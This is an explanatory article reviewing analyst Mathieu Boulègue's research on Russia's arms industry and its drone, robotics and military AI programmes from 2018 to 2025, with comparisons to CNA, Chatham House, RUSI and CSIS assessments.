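# Mathieu Boulègue on Russia's military AI and autonomy programs

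## Boulègue's career and his first work on Russian rearmament, to 2018

Mathieu Boulègue is a researcher and consultant who writes about Russia's armed forces, its arms industry, and military affairs in the Arctic. He is a consulting fellow in the Russia and Eurasia Programme at Chatham House, a policy institute in London. He does not specialize in AI, which his work usually covers briefly as one of several technologies that Russian arms makers are trying to develop. *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (2025), which he wrote alone, devotes little more than one of its roughly thirty pages to robotics and AI.

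Boulègue studied at Sciences Po Toulouse and took a master's degree in international conflict studies at King's College London. Before joining Chatham House, he worked in consultancy. An early profile by the European Leadership Network, a group of security specialists, describes him as a partner at the firm AESMA, where he built up its business in Russia and other post-Soviet states. In 2017 he published two short articles of his own on the Russian arms industry. By May 2018 he was a research fellow at Chatham House, where he also led the institute's work on the Arctic.

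Boulègue's profiles usually list three affiliations, two of which appear to be current. His July 2025 paper gives his Chatham House title, and CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, lists him as a senior fellow on its *Transatlantic Defense and Security* team page. The third post, Global Fellow at the Polar Institute, comes from an undated Wilson Center profile, *Mathieu Boulègue*, and has probably lapsed. In spring 2025 the Wilson Center (2025) told its members that an executive order had forced it to drop its planned programs and keep only a few fellowships. That September, *Think tank brings back fellows after Trump cuts* (Bravender, 2025) reported that fellows had received termination notices earlier in the year. A Foreign Policy Research Institute profile lists only the Chatham House and CEPA posts.

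The Russia Strategic Initiative of US European Command, the American military headquarters for Europe, paid for two of his later works, the 2025 paper and his report *The Impact of the War Against Ukraine on Russia's Arctic Posture*. Both carry a notice that the views do not necessarily represent those of the US government. The funding is relevant to the 2025 paper's advice to Western governments on how to weaken Russian industry, though it does not discredit the findings.

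### The arms industry and its plan

OPK is the Russian abbreviation for the country's military-industrial complex, which consists of arms makers, design bureaus and research institutes, most of them state-owned. These organizations follow a state armament program, or GPV, a multi-year plan for developing, buying, repairing and upgrading weapons. Each year the government turns part of the plan into contracts through a state defense order.

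Russia's state armament program is secret, and the sum attached to it is at best a rough guide. The first program covered 1996 to 2005 and had clearly failed by 1997. The defense ministry later estimated that purchases and research had reached 23 percent of the planned level. Sources also differ on the dates of the next program. Boulègue's 2025 paper gives 2025 to 2034, whereas Chomsky, in *Russia plans to modernise nuclear forces and defence industry*, reports from Kremlin materials that it will cover 2027 to 2036.

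### Remote control, automation, autonomy and AI

Writing about military drones often fails to distinguish these four terms. Suppose a unit sends a small drone to find a truck. If a pilot steers it by radio the whole way, watching through its camera, the drone is remotely controlled. An automated drone follows steps set in advance. It flies from one map coordinate to the next, whether or not there is a truck on the route, and returns home if the radio link fails.

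An autonomous drone performs some function without a person directing it at that moment, and it adjusts to what it encounters. It might search an area, pick out a truck and change course when the truck leaves the road. The line between autonomy and automation is blurred, since a fairly simple rule can also keep a camera on a moving object.

A system is "AI-enabled" if software that has learned from examples, such as thousands of pictures of trucks, does part of the work. A drone can therefore be both AI-enabled and remotely controlled, for example if the software only draws a box around the truck on the pilot's screen. Autonomy describes particular functions more than whole machines. A drone may find its own way to the area and still wait for a person to approve the strike, which specialists call having a human in the loop. Boulègue uses the broader term "robotization" to mean giving the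 armed forces more uncrewed machines, including those that people steer from a distance.

### The 2018 paper

In May 2018 Boulègue and Richard Connolly, a political economist of Russia at the University of Birmingham, published *Russia's New State Armament Programme*, a long study of the program President Putin had signed the previous December. Putin's spokesman told reporters that the decree was secret and would not discuss its contents (The Moscow Times, 2018). Connolly and Boulègue (2018) therefore used officials' statements, news reports, budgets and known contracts to forecast the program's likely shape.

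The paper does not list separate authors for its chapters, so its judgments belong to both authors. Two of its points can be traced to articles Boulègue wrote alone in 2017: that arms makers would come under pressure to prepare for sudden increases in output, and that Russia's leaders wanted to bring the industry closer to the civilian economy.

#### What the money would buy

The defense ministry was to receive about 19 trillion rubles, then worth $306 billion, between 2018 and 2027. The previous program, for 2011 to 2020, had the same nominal budget, but a ruble in 2018 bought roughly half of what it had in 2011. The new plan was therefore much smaller in real terms, and Connolly and Boulègue thought this made it more likely to be funded.

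They calculated that the state had spent around 9 trillion rubles under the old program by the end of 2017. Three more years at the 2017 rate would bring the total to 13.5 trillion, or 71 percent of the promised amount. For the new program, they took a pessimistic case in which the economy grew by no more than 2 percent a year, military spending fell to 4 percent of GDP, and weapons purchases kept their existing share of that spending. This still yielded about 17 trillion rubles by 2027, close to nine-tenths of the target. They warned that expecting a decade without a recession might be too optimistic, and none of their scenarios included a full-scale war.

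They expected most of the money to go to better versions of weapons Russia already had. The ground forces stood to gain most, with their share rising from 14 percent to almost a quarter, partly because fighting in Syria and eastern Ukraine had exposed gaps. They would receive upgraded T-72, T-80 and T-90 tanks, and perhaps about a hundred of the new T-14 Armatas. The air force would receive more Sukhoi fighters of established types and few of the new Su-57s. It also badly needed transport aircraft, having lost its Ukrainian partner Antonov. The navy would put long-range missiles on frigates and corvettes but get no new aircraft carriers. Nuclear forces remained a priority, and command-and-control systems, which carry information and orders between units, were another likely focus.

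At the end of 2017 the Russian defense ministry classed 59.5 percent of its equipment as modern, against a goal of 70 percent by 2020, but its definition included refurbished Soviet designs. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Assessment of the Russian Armed Forces State Armament Programme in 2011-2020* (2021) found that Russia had reached the 70 percent goal, that "modern" covered upgraded weapons as well as new ones, and that the forces had nonetheless grown considerably stronger. Julian Cooper, a British specialist whose budget estimates Connolly and Boulègue used, also expected a calmer decade. His *The Russian State Armament Programme, 2018* (2018) described a shift from intensive re-equipment to normal annual renewal.

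#### Where production would stick

Connolly and Boulègue were less concerned about money than about what Russia's factories could make. They were most concerned about shortages of machine tools and microelectronics, which Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, had called the industry's "Achilles' heels". By their account, Russia could not build the machine tools it needed, and those on sale in India and China did not meet Russian technical standards. Microelectronic components go into nearly everything the industry produces, including drones.

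Both shortages had worsened since 2014, when Western governments imposed sanctions and Ukraine ended military cooperation. Some 160 Ukrainian companies had supplied about 3,000 kinds of parts, including helicopter engines and the gas turbines for new frigates. Russia responded by replacing foreign components with its own, a policy called import substitution, and aimed for 85 percent domestic production by 2025. The program was already behind schedule. Where it worked, it raised costs because Russian factories had to start making parts they had previously bought.

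The industry also had older problems of its own. A manufacturer's revenue depended on its production costs, so a firm that became more efficient could expect to earn less. Military inspectors in the factories checked quality, but corruption among them reportedly undid much of the benefit. Subcontractors routinely delivered late. In early 2017, a factory in Podolsk delayed the Yars strategic missile because it ran short of money and could not buy electrical components for the launchers' hydraulic jacks.

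Connolly and Boulègue also saw a risk in the ministry's response to these problems, which was to favor a few large producers and repeatedly order proven designs. This was a sensible way to fill depots, but it gave firms no reason to develop anything the armed forces were not already asking for.

#### Research and development

The paper is most pessimistic about military research. Connolly and Boulègue expected the program to aim for more research funding, with military robotics, precision weapons and autonomous systems likely to figure prominently, but they doubted that Russia had the scientists and institutions to use it. Few young engineers wanted military careers, the average age in most design bureaus was high, and the number of weapons patents had collapsed since the 1990s. The armed forces also looked down on civilian research and often refused to work with it. This last weakness seems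 especially damaging in robotics and computing, where much of the useful work is civilian.

The state's main remedy was the Foundation for Advanced Research, which it set up in 2012 on the model of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The foundation had about 100 employees and $1.5 billion to last until 2020. Its task was to close the gap with the West within twenty years in advanced research fields including quantum computing and "intelligent weapons". Connolly and Boulègue thought it was unlikely to succeed, citing bureaucracy and corruption. They thought it was too early to judge twelve new research centers inside the defense ministry.

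The paper is inconsistent about how far these problems would hold Russia back. Its summary says there may be "some progress" in new-generation equipment, while its conclusion predicts "significant progress". The chapter on industry supports the more cautious wording, since it predicts that factories will struggle to mass-produce the most advanced systems. Connolly and Boulègue were more consistent about the overall threat. In *Russia's Military*, an article based on the paper, they argued that Russia would grow more confident near its borders but remain far from able to overwhelm larger, better-equipped rivals.

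#### Drones in 2018

The paper discusses drones mainly as a way to find targets for artillery. Russian troops had used them for this in combat in Ukraine, and the defense ministry now treated such drones as a priority purchase for artillery brigades. The aim was a single automated system in which a drone would spot a target, the network would pass on its position, and a battery would fire. Combat had shown that this required real-time data links. It had also led Russia to streamline its armed drone projects. The Uran-6, an uncrewed ground vehicle for demining, had carried out its first mission in Syria.

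From this experience, Connolly and Boulègue predicted that purchases would shift toward precision weapons, drones, electronic warfare (jamming and otherwise disrupting an enemy's signals) and military robotics. On robotics they cited Samuel Bendett, an American specialist who co-wrote with Boulègue three years later. They gave expected numbers of tanks, fighters and submarines, often exact ones, but named no drone model and did not estimate how many drones Russia would buy.

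Connolly and Boulègue's paper does not mention artificial intelligence. It uses the phrase "autonomous systems" and lists them in its conclusion among the strengths of the future force, but it never defines the term or identifies a Russian weapon that chose its own course or target. The paper is therefore good evidence that they saw uncrewed machines becoming more important, but it cannot be used as an early forecast for or against military AI.

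Rogozin had named uncrewed vehicles and automated command systems among the program's goals, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Land and Airborne Forces Biggest ‘Winners’ of 2018–2025 Russian Armaments Program*. In a November 2017 memo for the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia, Dmitry Gorenburg expected Russia to narrow the gap with its competitors in drones but to remain well behind in automated control systems. A lag in control systems was a problem for the scheme that Connolly and Boulègue described, because a drone's images help a gun crew only if they arrive in time. The army had planned to equip 40 brigades with an automated command system by 2020, but the Jamestown Foundation already expected it to miss that deadline.

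## The two reports of 2021 and what Boulègue contributed

Two long reports on Russian military technology appeared in 2021. In May, CNA, a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia, released a study of AI and autonomy in Russia. Boulègue did not help write it. In September, Chatham House published a broader paper on Russia's advanced weapons. Boulègue edited it and wrote the opening chapter. Samuel Bendett, the robotics specialist whom Connolly and Boulègue had cited in 2018, wrote for both reports.

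*Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021) covers nuclear weapons, space systems, robotics and AI, as well as the institutions that do Russia's military research. Each of the six authors is responsible for their own chapter, and all six agreed on the summary and closing recommendations. Boulègue also moderated a workshop at which the other five presented on the same subjects. The Russia Strategic Initiative, which later funded his 2025 paper, also supported this one.

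The findings on robotics therefore come from Bendett, and those on AI from Margarita Konaev, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Boulègue's chapter is five pages long, and he mentions AI only when he outlines the later chapters.

### Boulègue's argument

According to Boulègue, Russia's leaders see their country as a great power already in conflict with stronger opponents, chiefly the United States and NATO and increasingly China, and believe its conventional forces are inferior. Drawing on a chapter by the Norwegian scholar Katarzyna Zysk, he argues that they have responded by looking for asymmetric advantages, which get around an opponent's strengths, instead of trying to catch up in every area. For example, most American and NATO weapons depend on satellite links and GPS, so a force that can jam those signals does not need equally good weapons.

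He then turns to what the OPK can supply. Much of what Russia calls modern is upgraded older equipment, which he says fills gaps until new weapons arrive. Even many officially new systems descend from designs of the 1980s and 1990s. Boulègue thought these systems could still pose a threat, writing in his chapter for Chatham House that Russian technology "only needs to be good enough to contest and deny" a stronger opponent's advantage.

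This is a useful correction to rankings of who has the most advanced technology. A drone can find targets for artillery with an ordinary camera and a pilot on the ground. But Boulègue gives no test for when a weapon is good enough, so almost any working weapon might qualify. His standard is also defensive. Weapons that can deny an opponent its advantage may still be inadequate for taking and holding territory.

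Boulègue did think the industry could innovate when the armed forces pressed it to. His main example is the 2008 war with Georgia, a "wake-up call" after which, he says, Russia built a complete industrial base for drones and electronic warfare. This seems too generous about drones. Bendett reports in the same paper that Russian forces in Syria badly missed having drones that could strike distant targets, and had to send crewed aircraft instead. The military acquired its first official combat drone, the Orion, only in late 2020.

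Russia used Ukraine from 2014 and Syria from 2015 as testing grounds. Arms industry engineers went to Syria with the troops to try out new systems in combat. Boulègue expected the lessons, especially on command systems, drones, defenses against drones, demining and jamming, to shape Russian purchases well into the 2020s.

Finally, Boulègue argued that when Putin unveiled a set of new strategic weapons in March 2018, the announcement helped Russia control the story of a technological race it had declared itself part of. In such cases, he wrote, "the message itself becomes the weapon". He concluded that outsiders must check each Russian claim against research on what exists.

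### Bendett on robotics

In May 2021, Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, announced that the country had begun mass-producing robots with AI that could fight autonomously. He did not name a model, and Russian specialists argued over which machines he might have meant. Bendett, who recounts the episode in his chapter, found that Russian officials used "robotic", "unmanned" and "autonomous" for machines that a human operator almost always controlled remotely.

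Drones were the most developed branch. After using them around the clock in Syria, the defense ministry placed drone companies throughout the army. Their main task was to find targets for artillery and missiles, as Connolly and Boulègue had described in 2018. The Orlan-10, which had a range of 120 kilometers, was also part of a system that jammed mobile phones.

Strike drones lagged behind. The 2020 war over Nagorny Karabakh showed what a conventional army could do with armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive onto a target. Russia had neither in active service during that war, and afterward the ministry told industry to move faster. In February 2021 the state corporation Rostec said it had tested two loitering munitions, the Kub and the Lancet, in Syria. More ambitious designs were further off. The ministry wanted an Su-57 fighter pilot to direct several heavy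 S-70 Okhotnik drones, and it planned to put AI on board the Okhotnik so it could operate autonomously.

On the ground, the Uran-6 demining vehicle was now entering service. The armed Uran-9 had done badly in Syria, where it had trouble moving, communicating and firing, and its operators struggled to see its surroundings. Some Russian analysts thought heavy artillery would destroy such vehicles in a major battle. The ministry bought the Uran-9 anyway and planned an experimental unit of twenty to learn how to use them. Engineers at the Foundation for Advanced Research worked on autonomy with a separate test vehicle, the Marker, which they used to try out computer vision, independent movement and control of swarms.

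The clearest exceptions to remote control are at sea. The foundation said its Vityaz vehicle relied entirely on its own AI when it reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in 2020. But exploring a trench is very different from combat, and Bendett found that only one of Russia's many maritime robots, the Galtel, had worked in a war zone, where it mapped the waters around the Syrian port of Tartus.

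Bendett also noted that official policy contradicted itself, because the ministry repeatedly promised that people would control these weapons while its planners described full autonomy as the eventual goal. He thought they might intend a person to approve the targets and the machine to do the rest, but no public statement settled the matter. He warned that progress was not assured, because Russian industry still struggled to make engines and microelectronics.

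### Konaev on AI

Konaev describes a practical Russian approach to AI, in which military planners mostly discussed it as a way to improve methods they already used. She concentrates on electronic warfare, uncrewed systems and information warfare. She also recognizes the limits of Russian AI research. Between 2010 and 2018, American researchers published 58 times as many papers on machine learning as Russian researchers did, and 42 times as many on computer vision.

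Her most concrete military example is the Bylina, an electronic warfare system. According to news reports, it identifies enemy radios and radars, selects a way to suppress them and sends orders to individual jamming stations. Observers spotted it in eastern Ukraine in 2018, and the ministry reportedly planned to deliver it to units by 2025. The system is highly automated, but it is unclear from the reports how much of that automation depends on software that learns. Konaev also cites an outside expert who expected AI to bring no sudden leap in Russian jamming.

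Konaev's evidence on cyberattacks has the same limit. In 2015, Russian attackers cut power in Ukraine by operating each substation by hand. In a second attack a year later, malicious code found the circuit-breaker controls and switched them automatically. The two attacks are good evidence of growing automation, but she says it remains to be seen what machine learning would add.

She also argues that combat trials give Russia data for training algorithms and give soldiers practice working with machines. This is plausible, but her example is the Uran-9, a remotely controlled vehicle that kept losing contact with its operators, so engineers probably learned more from it about radio links than about AI.

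Konaev concludes that Russia "does not need to be an AI superpower" to use the technology against Western interests. This is close to Boulègue's "good enough" argument, applied to software. In 2021 her conclusion was mainly about potential, since she found that all of Russia's drones and ground vehicles except prototypes were still remotely operated.

### What the six authors recommended

In the joint chapter of the Chatham House paper, the six authors warned that Western governments could buy the wrong equipment if they exaggerated Russian weapons, and could miss unexpected uses of modest technology if they dismissed those weapons because the OPK was troubled. They thought that both Russia and Western analysts had probably overstated progress on some very fast missiles, and that Russia's anti-satellite weapons still lacked a clear mission. They advised judging each system by whether factories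 could produce it and units had received it.

They also advised NATO not to copy Russian weapons, arguing that it would be cheaper to attack what those weapons depend on, such as sensors and command links. They recommended tighter sanctions on precision engineering and electronic components, the same weak points that Connolly and Boulègue had identified in 2018. Their advice is not fully consistent, because they also wanted the West to signal that it would use advanced systems "to match Russia's".

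They were fairly calm about autonomy. They considered the United States and NATO already superior in autonomous systems and urged them to spread that technology through the alliance and protect it from attack. They thought Russia was years away from having units that mixed crewed and uncrewed ground vehicles.

### The CNA report

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021) surveyed the whole field, civilian as well as military. Bendett wrote it with Jeffrey Edmonds, Michael Kofman, Dmitry Gorenburg, Anya Fink, Julian Waller, Mary Chesnut and Kasey Stricklin. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then responsible for bringing AI into the American armed forces, sponsored the report.

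The team spent a year collecting Russian-language laws, official statements, company material, military journals and news reports, all from open sources. They cautioned that many people who write about AI do not understand it, and that they had not attempted a technical review. Their long table of Russian systems needs particular care because it includes any system that a source had linked to AI or autonomy, so it lists claims and projects more than working weapons. Hildebrandt (2021), reviewing the study in a German journal, also noted that information was limited because Russia's leaders generally do not disclose the current state of their military AI.

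#### The state, the workforce and the command post

Edmonds and colleagues found that the Russian government drove AI development, largely through state-owned companies and federal money. Some Russians worried that this discouraged initiative and risk-taking. The country was also short of technical experts, partly because many had left for better-paid jobs abroad. The government had set up many training programs, but the team expected the shortage to hold back innovation for some time.

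Much of the armed forces' interest in AI concerned helping commanders handle information. Shoigu said in 2019 that the ministry had a system for predicting wars. Analysts would enter details of past campaigns, such as the ships, aircraft and missiles assembled against Yugoslavia, and the system would sound an alarm and recommend a response when a similar force gathered elsewhere. The CNA team found little public information on how the system coded past wars or learned from mistakes.

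Automated control systems had a firmer basis. In a June 2019 exercise in Crimea, one such system linked air defense batteries, aircraft and naval forces against a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles. Human operators still ran these systems, but the ministry expected AI to eventually find targets and assign missiles to them without human intervention.

#### Who stays in control

Russian officials disagreed about whether that was desirable. Putin said in 2020 that people must ultimately control AI systems, which he called "faithful assistants". General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, thought the move from human control toward greater autonomy was inevitable and wanted Russia to plan for it. Other military writers doubted that software could replace a commander's judgment, because there was too little data to train it for unusual situations.

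Edmonds and colleagues found no Russian account of where human control should end and independent action begin. The armed forces also lacked clear official definitions. Their military encyclopedia describes a robotic system as one that can act either autonomously or with an operator in the loop. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Shoigu's announcement would have been much easier to check if Russia had used a similar definition.

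#### The autonomous weapons talks

The same uncertainty affected diplomacy. Governments had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional arms. Russia took part but opposed new binding rules, and it stayed away from the September 2020 session after failing to have it postponed.

Russian diplomats argued that countries had not agreed on a definition, that an early ban could hinder useful civilian technology, and that existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covered such weapons. They also said the discussion was premature because fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

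The first of these objections has some merit, since even specialists define autonomy in widely different ways. The last is hard to reconcile with what Russian officials were saying at home. About a week after CNA cleared its report for release, Shoigu announced that Russia was already mass-producing robots that could fight by themselves. Either he was exaggerating, as Bendett's findings suggest, or the diplomats' argument was out of date.

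Russia accepted "meaningful human control" as a possible basis for agreement, although the CNA team doubted that governments could agree on what "meaningful" required. The United States also opposed binding rules, but the team singled out Russia as unwilling to help even with definitions and a framework. The team expected Russia to keep resisting limits as long as autonomous systems remained a defense priority.

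### Comparing the reports, and the 2022 revision

The two reports agree closely on military robotics, but they are not independent confirmation of each other, because Bendett took the equipment tables in his Chatham House chapter from the CNA study and Konaev cites it too. They differ more in emphasis. The CNA team mainly examined whether Russia had the people, companies and institutions to develop AI, and saw serious weaknesses in all three. The Chatham House report focused more on what Russia could do to NATO with the technology it had. Both assessments can be right, because a country with weak AI research can still field effective jammers and reconnaissance drones.

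Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led the CNA analysts to revise their view. In 2021 they had thought a Russian breakthrough unlikely but had seen some improvement. In September 2022 they called the outlook "bleak" in a short sequel, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), which they presented as their reflections and not as a sourced study.

Reconnaissance drones had helped Russian artillery with some success, but Ukrainian defenses destroyed many of them. Russia still lacked long-range combat drones, a gap Bendett had described a year earlier, and was apparently turning to Iran for them. Its troops also relied on commercial Chinese quadcopters, which volunteers helped deliver. Combat ground robots were absent. The analysts had found no use of AI by Russian forces in Ukraine, although they acknowledged that such use is seldom visible.

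They were equally gloomy about the wider sector, where the war had greatly worsened the loss of skilled workers and sanctions had cut access to foreign hardware and software. Samsung and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had withdrawn from their Russian partnerships. Huawei, which the 2021 report had treated as the main driver of AI cooperation with China, had partly left the Russian market because it feared American penalties.

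The Russian government was still pursuing military AI. In August 2022 the defense ministry formally created the department for AI in weapons that it had first announced in April 2021. CNA expected the department to take over direction of existing military AI projects.

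## How war and sanctions changed his view of the arms industry, 2022 to 2025

In *Assessing Russian plans for military regeneration* (2024), Boulègue, Bronk and colleagues examined how quickly Russia could rebuild its forces while still fighting in Ukraine. Boulègue alone wrote the introduction, the conclusion and the chapter on the arms industry. His five co-authors covered manpower, the army, air power, the navy, and technologies including cyber operations, electronic warfare and AI.

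His introduction described Russia's armed forces as "rapidly reconstituting" even though Ukraine had destroyed substantial parts of the army. In the conclusion he wrote that Russia could absorb losses, adapt its command structure and keep producing basic weapons, and that it remained a credible threat to NATO. Its long-range missiles and layered air defenses concerned him most. He left open whether the armed forces could learn lasting lessons from the war.

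A year earlier, he had co-written a less favorable assessment. In *Understanding Russia's military vulnerabilities* (2023), Luzin, Boulègue and others argued after twelve months of war that systemic weaknesses would prevent Russian forces from quickly correcting their mistakes.

In his 2024 chapter on Russia's arms industry (the OPK), Boulègue called its situation "untenable", although he also called it "a formidable and resilient force". He thought the industry could supply the current war but would struggle to develop the weapons Russia would later need against NATO. In 2021 he had argued that the shock of the war with Georgia pushed the industry to innovate, but by 2024 he thought the far larger war in Ukraine was using up its capacity to do so.

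### From scarce parts to simpler weapons

Boulègue set out this argument in full in his July 2025 paper. Russia was then spending more on defense than at any time since the Cold War, a projected 6.3 percent of GDP in 2025, but he thought the money had done little for arms makers' finances. By his account, the state does not pay for weapons in advance, so firms borrow to build them and then complain that the payments do not cover both production costs and interest. He also writes that more than a third of Russia's GDP comes from the OPK, which can hardly be right. He may have meant the federal budget, almost a third of which went to defense and security by 2023.

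Sanctions limit what these firms can buy. Boulègue's rule of thumb is that the more advanced a Russian weapon is, the more it depends on imports. Firms can smuggle in Western chips through intermediaries or buy substitutes, mostly from China, that do not fully fit Russian designs. Engineers then often have to refit the weapon with simpler electronics or optics. The refitted weapons are cheaper and easier to make in large numbers but less reliable, and he links them to misfires and accidents. *Russian Strategic Decision Making*, from Air University, the US Air Force's center for military education, likewise describes how commercial chips force engineers to redesign hardware and software and leave the finished weapons less accurate.

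Factories face a slower problem with machine tools, the lathes, laser cutters and computer-controlled machines that shape metal parts. Experts cited by Boulègue estimate that Russian industry as a whole imports 70 to 90 percent of its machine tools, historically from Europe, Japan and the United States. The OPK uses most of the tools available in the country. Longer shifts wear them out, and sanctions make spare parts hard to find. Russia has therefore turned to China, whose share of imported tools rose from 13 percent, at a date Boulègue doesn't give, to almost 90 percent in 2023. He considers the Chinese tools generally less precise, so parts made on them may fit less well.

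The OPK also lacks skilled workers. Boulègue puts the labor gap at 140,000 to 400,000. The lower number comes from the industry ministry in July 2024. For the higher one, about a fifth of the workforce, he cites a November 2022 article by Luzin and a 2024 CNA report. He adds that about 70,000 IT specialists have left Russia since 2022, but that estimate comes from a Finnish government report of June 2022, so it misses everyone who left or returned later. Putin said in February 2024 that the OPK had created 520,000 jobs since the invasion. Even if accurate, that figure is compatible with Boulègue's view that the industry is short of trained people more than of people in general.

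Factories have inferior parts, worn tools and too few skilled workers, so they do best with weapons they already know how to make. They have also refurbished old Soviet equipment, and Russia has sent tanks as old as the T-54 and T-55 to the front. Boulègue accepts that this can work in a war of attrition, where quantity often matters more than sophistication. But he is concerned that designers have fewer chances to turn a prototype into a finished weapon, because the armed forces prefer combat-tested hardware to something new.

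He calls the result "innovation stagnation". In his view, Russia's research institutes still produce inventive designs, but its factories struggle to manufacture them in quantity, and most progress will consist of small improvements to older weapons. He sees even the hypersonic missiles that Russia has fired at Ukraine as largely improvements of this kind.

The evidence is weakest for this last step. Boulègue notes that Russia ranked 59th of 133 countries in the 2024 Global Innovation Index, but the index measures whole economies, and Russia's position had been falling since 2017. He also returns to the fall in military patents noted in the 2018 paper, though he acknowledges that many patents remain secret. Both trends began well before the full-scale invasion, so they cannot show how much the war itself harmed weapons research.

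### Why civilian ideas rarely reach the OPK

Boulègue traces part of the stagnation to the way Russia organizes military research. State institutes and design bureaus that date from Soviet times do most of it, and a defense ministry directorate coordinates the work. Officials classify too much, and the military and civilian researchers do not trust each other. A civilian firm with a useful sensor, for example, might never learn that a missile designer needs one, because the requirement is secret.

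Rostec controls about 75 percent of arms companies, and Boulègue argues that its dominance has stifled competition and research. Before the war, the government wanted civilian and dual-use goods to make up 30 percent of the OPK's output by 2025 and half by 2030. Meeting those targets might have brought arms makers closer to civilian technology, but the war made that impossible.

The government had tried to open up military research through two newer institutions. One was the Foundation for Advanced Research, the DARPA-style agency that Connolly and Boulègue had doubted in 2018. The other was ERA, a military "technopolis" that the defense ministry founded in 2018 in Anapa, on the Black Sea. Both work on AI, robotics, autonomous systems and quantum computing, and try to turn research into military equipment.

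ERA recruits from universities and civilian institutes. The ministry moved several of its own scientific units there, and the main arms makers take part through joint projects. In principle, a student with a promising algorithm could work beside the officers who might use it and the company that might build it. But a ministry directorate supervises ERA's research. Boulègue also thinks the arms makers may bring their bureaucracy with them, in which case ERA could reproduce the system it was supposed to loosen.

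Money is the other constraint. Boulègue puts the foundation's initial budget at about $70 million a year for 40 to 50 projects, or less than $2 million each, which is very little for weapons research. He takes this figure from the 2018 paper, which also gives a total of $1.5 billion for 2012 to 2020. That total would average nearly $190 million a year, so the initial budget is a poor guide to the foundation's later resources. Boulègue does not say how many projects ERA or the foundation has brought into service, though that number would be a better way to judge them than their budgets.

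Since 2022, civilian ideas have also reached the troops through less official channels. *The Russian arms industry and sanctions* (Facon, 2026) describes a "popular OPK" of volunteers, engineers, small businesses and soldiers who make drones, electronics and 3D-printed parts, largely with private donations. Andrei Belousov, the economist who became defense minister in May 2024, set up a technical council to support their best work and expand production where it made sense. Boulègue's claim that contact with the civilian world "rarely happens" in the OPK now looks too sweeping, although he makes an exception for drone companies. Facon, a specialist on Russian defense at a Paris research foundation, shares Boulègue's doubts about the long run. She notes that Russian state bodies tend to absorb successful private ventures, which has seldom led to much innovation.

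### His advice to Western governments

Boulègue wants Western governments to speed up the OPK's decline. He recommends that they tighten export controls, penalize foreign partners that help Russia, act against smuggling networks, and encourage skilled workers to leave. In 2024 he also proposed sanctions on the civilian industries that supply arms makers, including consumer electronics, metallurgy and agrochemicals. The aim was to make Russia use cheap components where quality matters most, for example in satellites and electronic warfare. He warned in 2025 that easing sanctions would considerably help Russia modernize, and that a ceasefire would let it rearm faster if it kept military spending high.

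Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics also saw civilian suppliers as important. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, their July 2025 report found that the OPK still depended on foreign suppliers and on civilian firms that no government had sanctioned.

The Russia Strategic Initiative funded both the 2024 report and the 2025 paper. The main practical objection to Boulègue's advice is that China passes Western goods on to Russia and increasingly sells it Chinese components and industrial equipment. Facon cites French economists who found that countries outside the sanctions regime had fully replaced a third of the sanctioned products, and two-thirds of the strategically important ones.

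According to Facon, the Russian military has admitted that sanctions raised the price of microelectronics by 30 percent. But unless China cooperates, tighter controls will probably make production slower and more expensive without stopping it. Encouraging engineers to emigrate depends less on China, but Boulègue does not say what visas or jobs Western governments should offer them.

### Analysts who see more resilience

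Boulègue expected the OPK to "muddle through" with weapons that were "good enough" for Ukraine, and wrote that its problems were not insurmountable. He disagrees with more optimistic assessments mainly about how much the industry has grown and whether its weapons can still improve.

Boulègue's 2025 conclusion that there had been "little change" in Russia's military output since the invasion is hard to defend. Facon reports increased production of artillery ammunition, rocket launchers, several types of missile, tanks and air defense systems. In his own paper, Boulègue says that makers of armored vehicles were doing comparatively well, and cites Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin's claim that their output had tripled in 2023.

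Facon attributes the growth partly to Russia's Soviet inheritance. The state had required arms makers to keep spare production capacity in case of war, and in October 2023 it allowed them to use that capacity. Factories also attracted thousands of workers with wages of up to twice the national median. However, much of the apparent production was old equipment that had been repaired or upgraded, and by early 2025 most experts thought stocks of it were running low.

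She is also less certain than Boulègue that Russia prepared badly for sanctions. He says the OPK failed to stockpile enough components after 2014, whereas she thinks it probably built substantial reserves. In 2025, Ukrainian officials reported finding more Russian and Belarusian electronics in missile wreckage. The parts were worse than Western ones, but the missiles still worked. Import substitution may therefore have achieved more in electronics than Boulègue thinks, although Facon cautions that sanctions may simply have left Russia with fewer Western parts to use. She still expects slow degradation, which is close to his forecast.

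*A Methodology for Degrading the Arms of the Russian Federation*, a 2024 paper from the London defense institute RUSI, challenges the idea of innovation stagnation more directly. It found that Russia had expanded production of core weapons and kept making some important capabilities more sophisticated. Boulègue cites the paper when discussing smuggling and sanctions but does not address that finding. If some weapons improved during the war, stagnation describes parts of the OPK better than the whole. He does call for more research into which sectors are doing worst.

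In *Rebuilding to Reconquer*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Bergmann (2026) considers the industry significantly changed after four years of war. He argues that it can now rapidly increase production of weapons that have worked in battle, by combining Soviet-style allocation of resources with some market mechanisms. The report examines four established firms, including the tank maker Uralvagonzavod and the air defense producer Almaz-Antey, and one new firm, Ushkuynik. Bergmann also co-wrote one of the 2023 studies on which Boulègue based his list of the industry's shortages.

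Boulègue and Bergmann describe similar behavior, but Boulègue treats Russia's concentration on proven weapons as a symptom of decline, while Bergmann sees the speed at which Russia can produce them as a threat to NATO. Bergmann's view seems more useful for the next few years, since a large stock of adequate missiles is dangerous even if no newer design is ready to replace them. Connolly's *Red Star Rising?* (2026), a report with the same American military sponsor, has a chapter heading that would also suit Boulègue's argument, "Reconstitution without transformation".

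### Russian arms output in 2026

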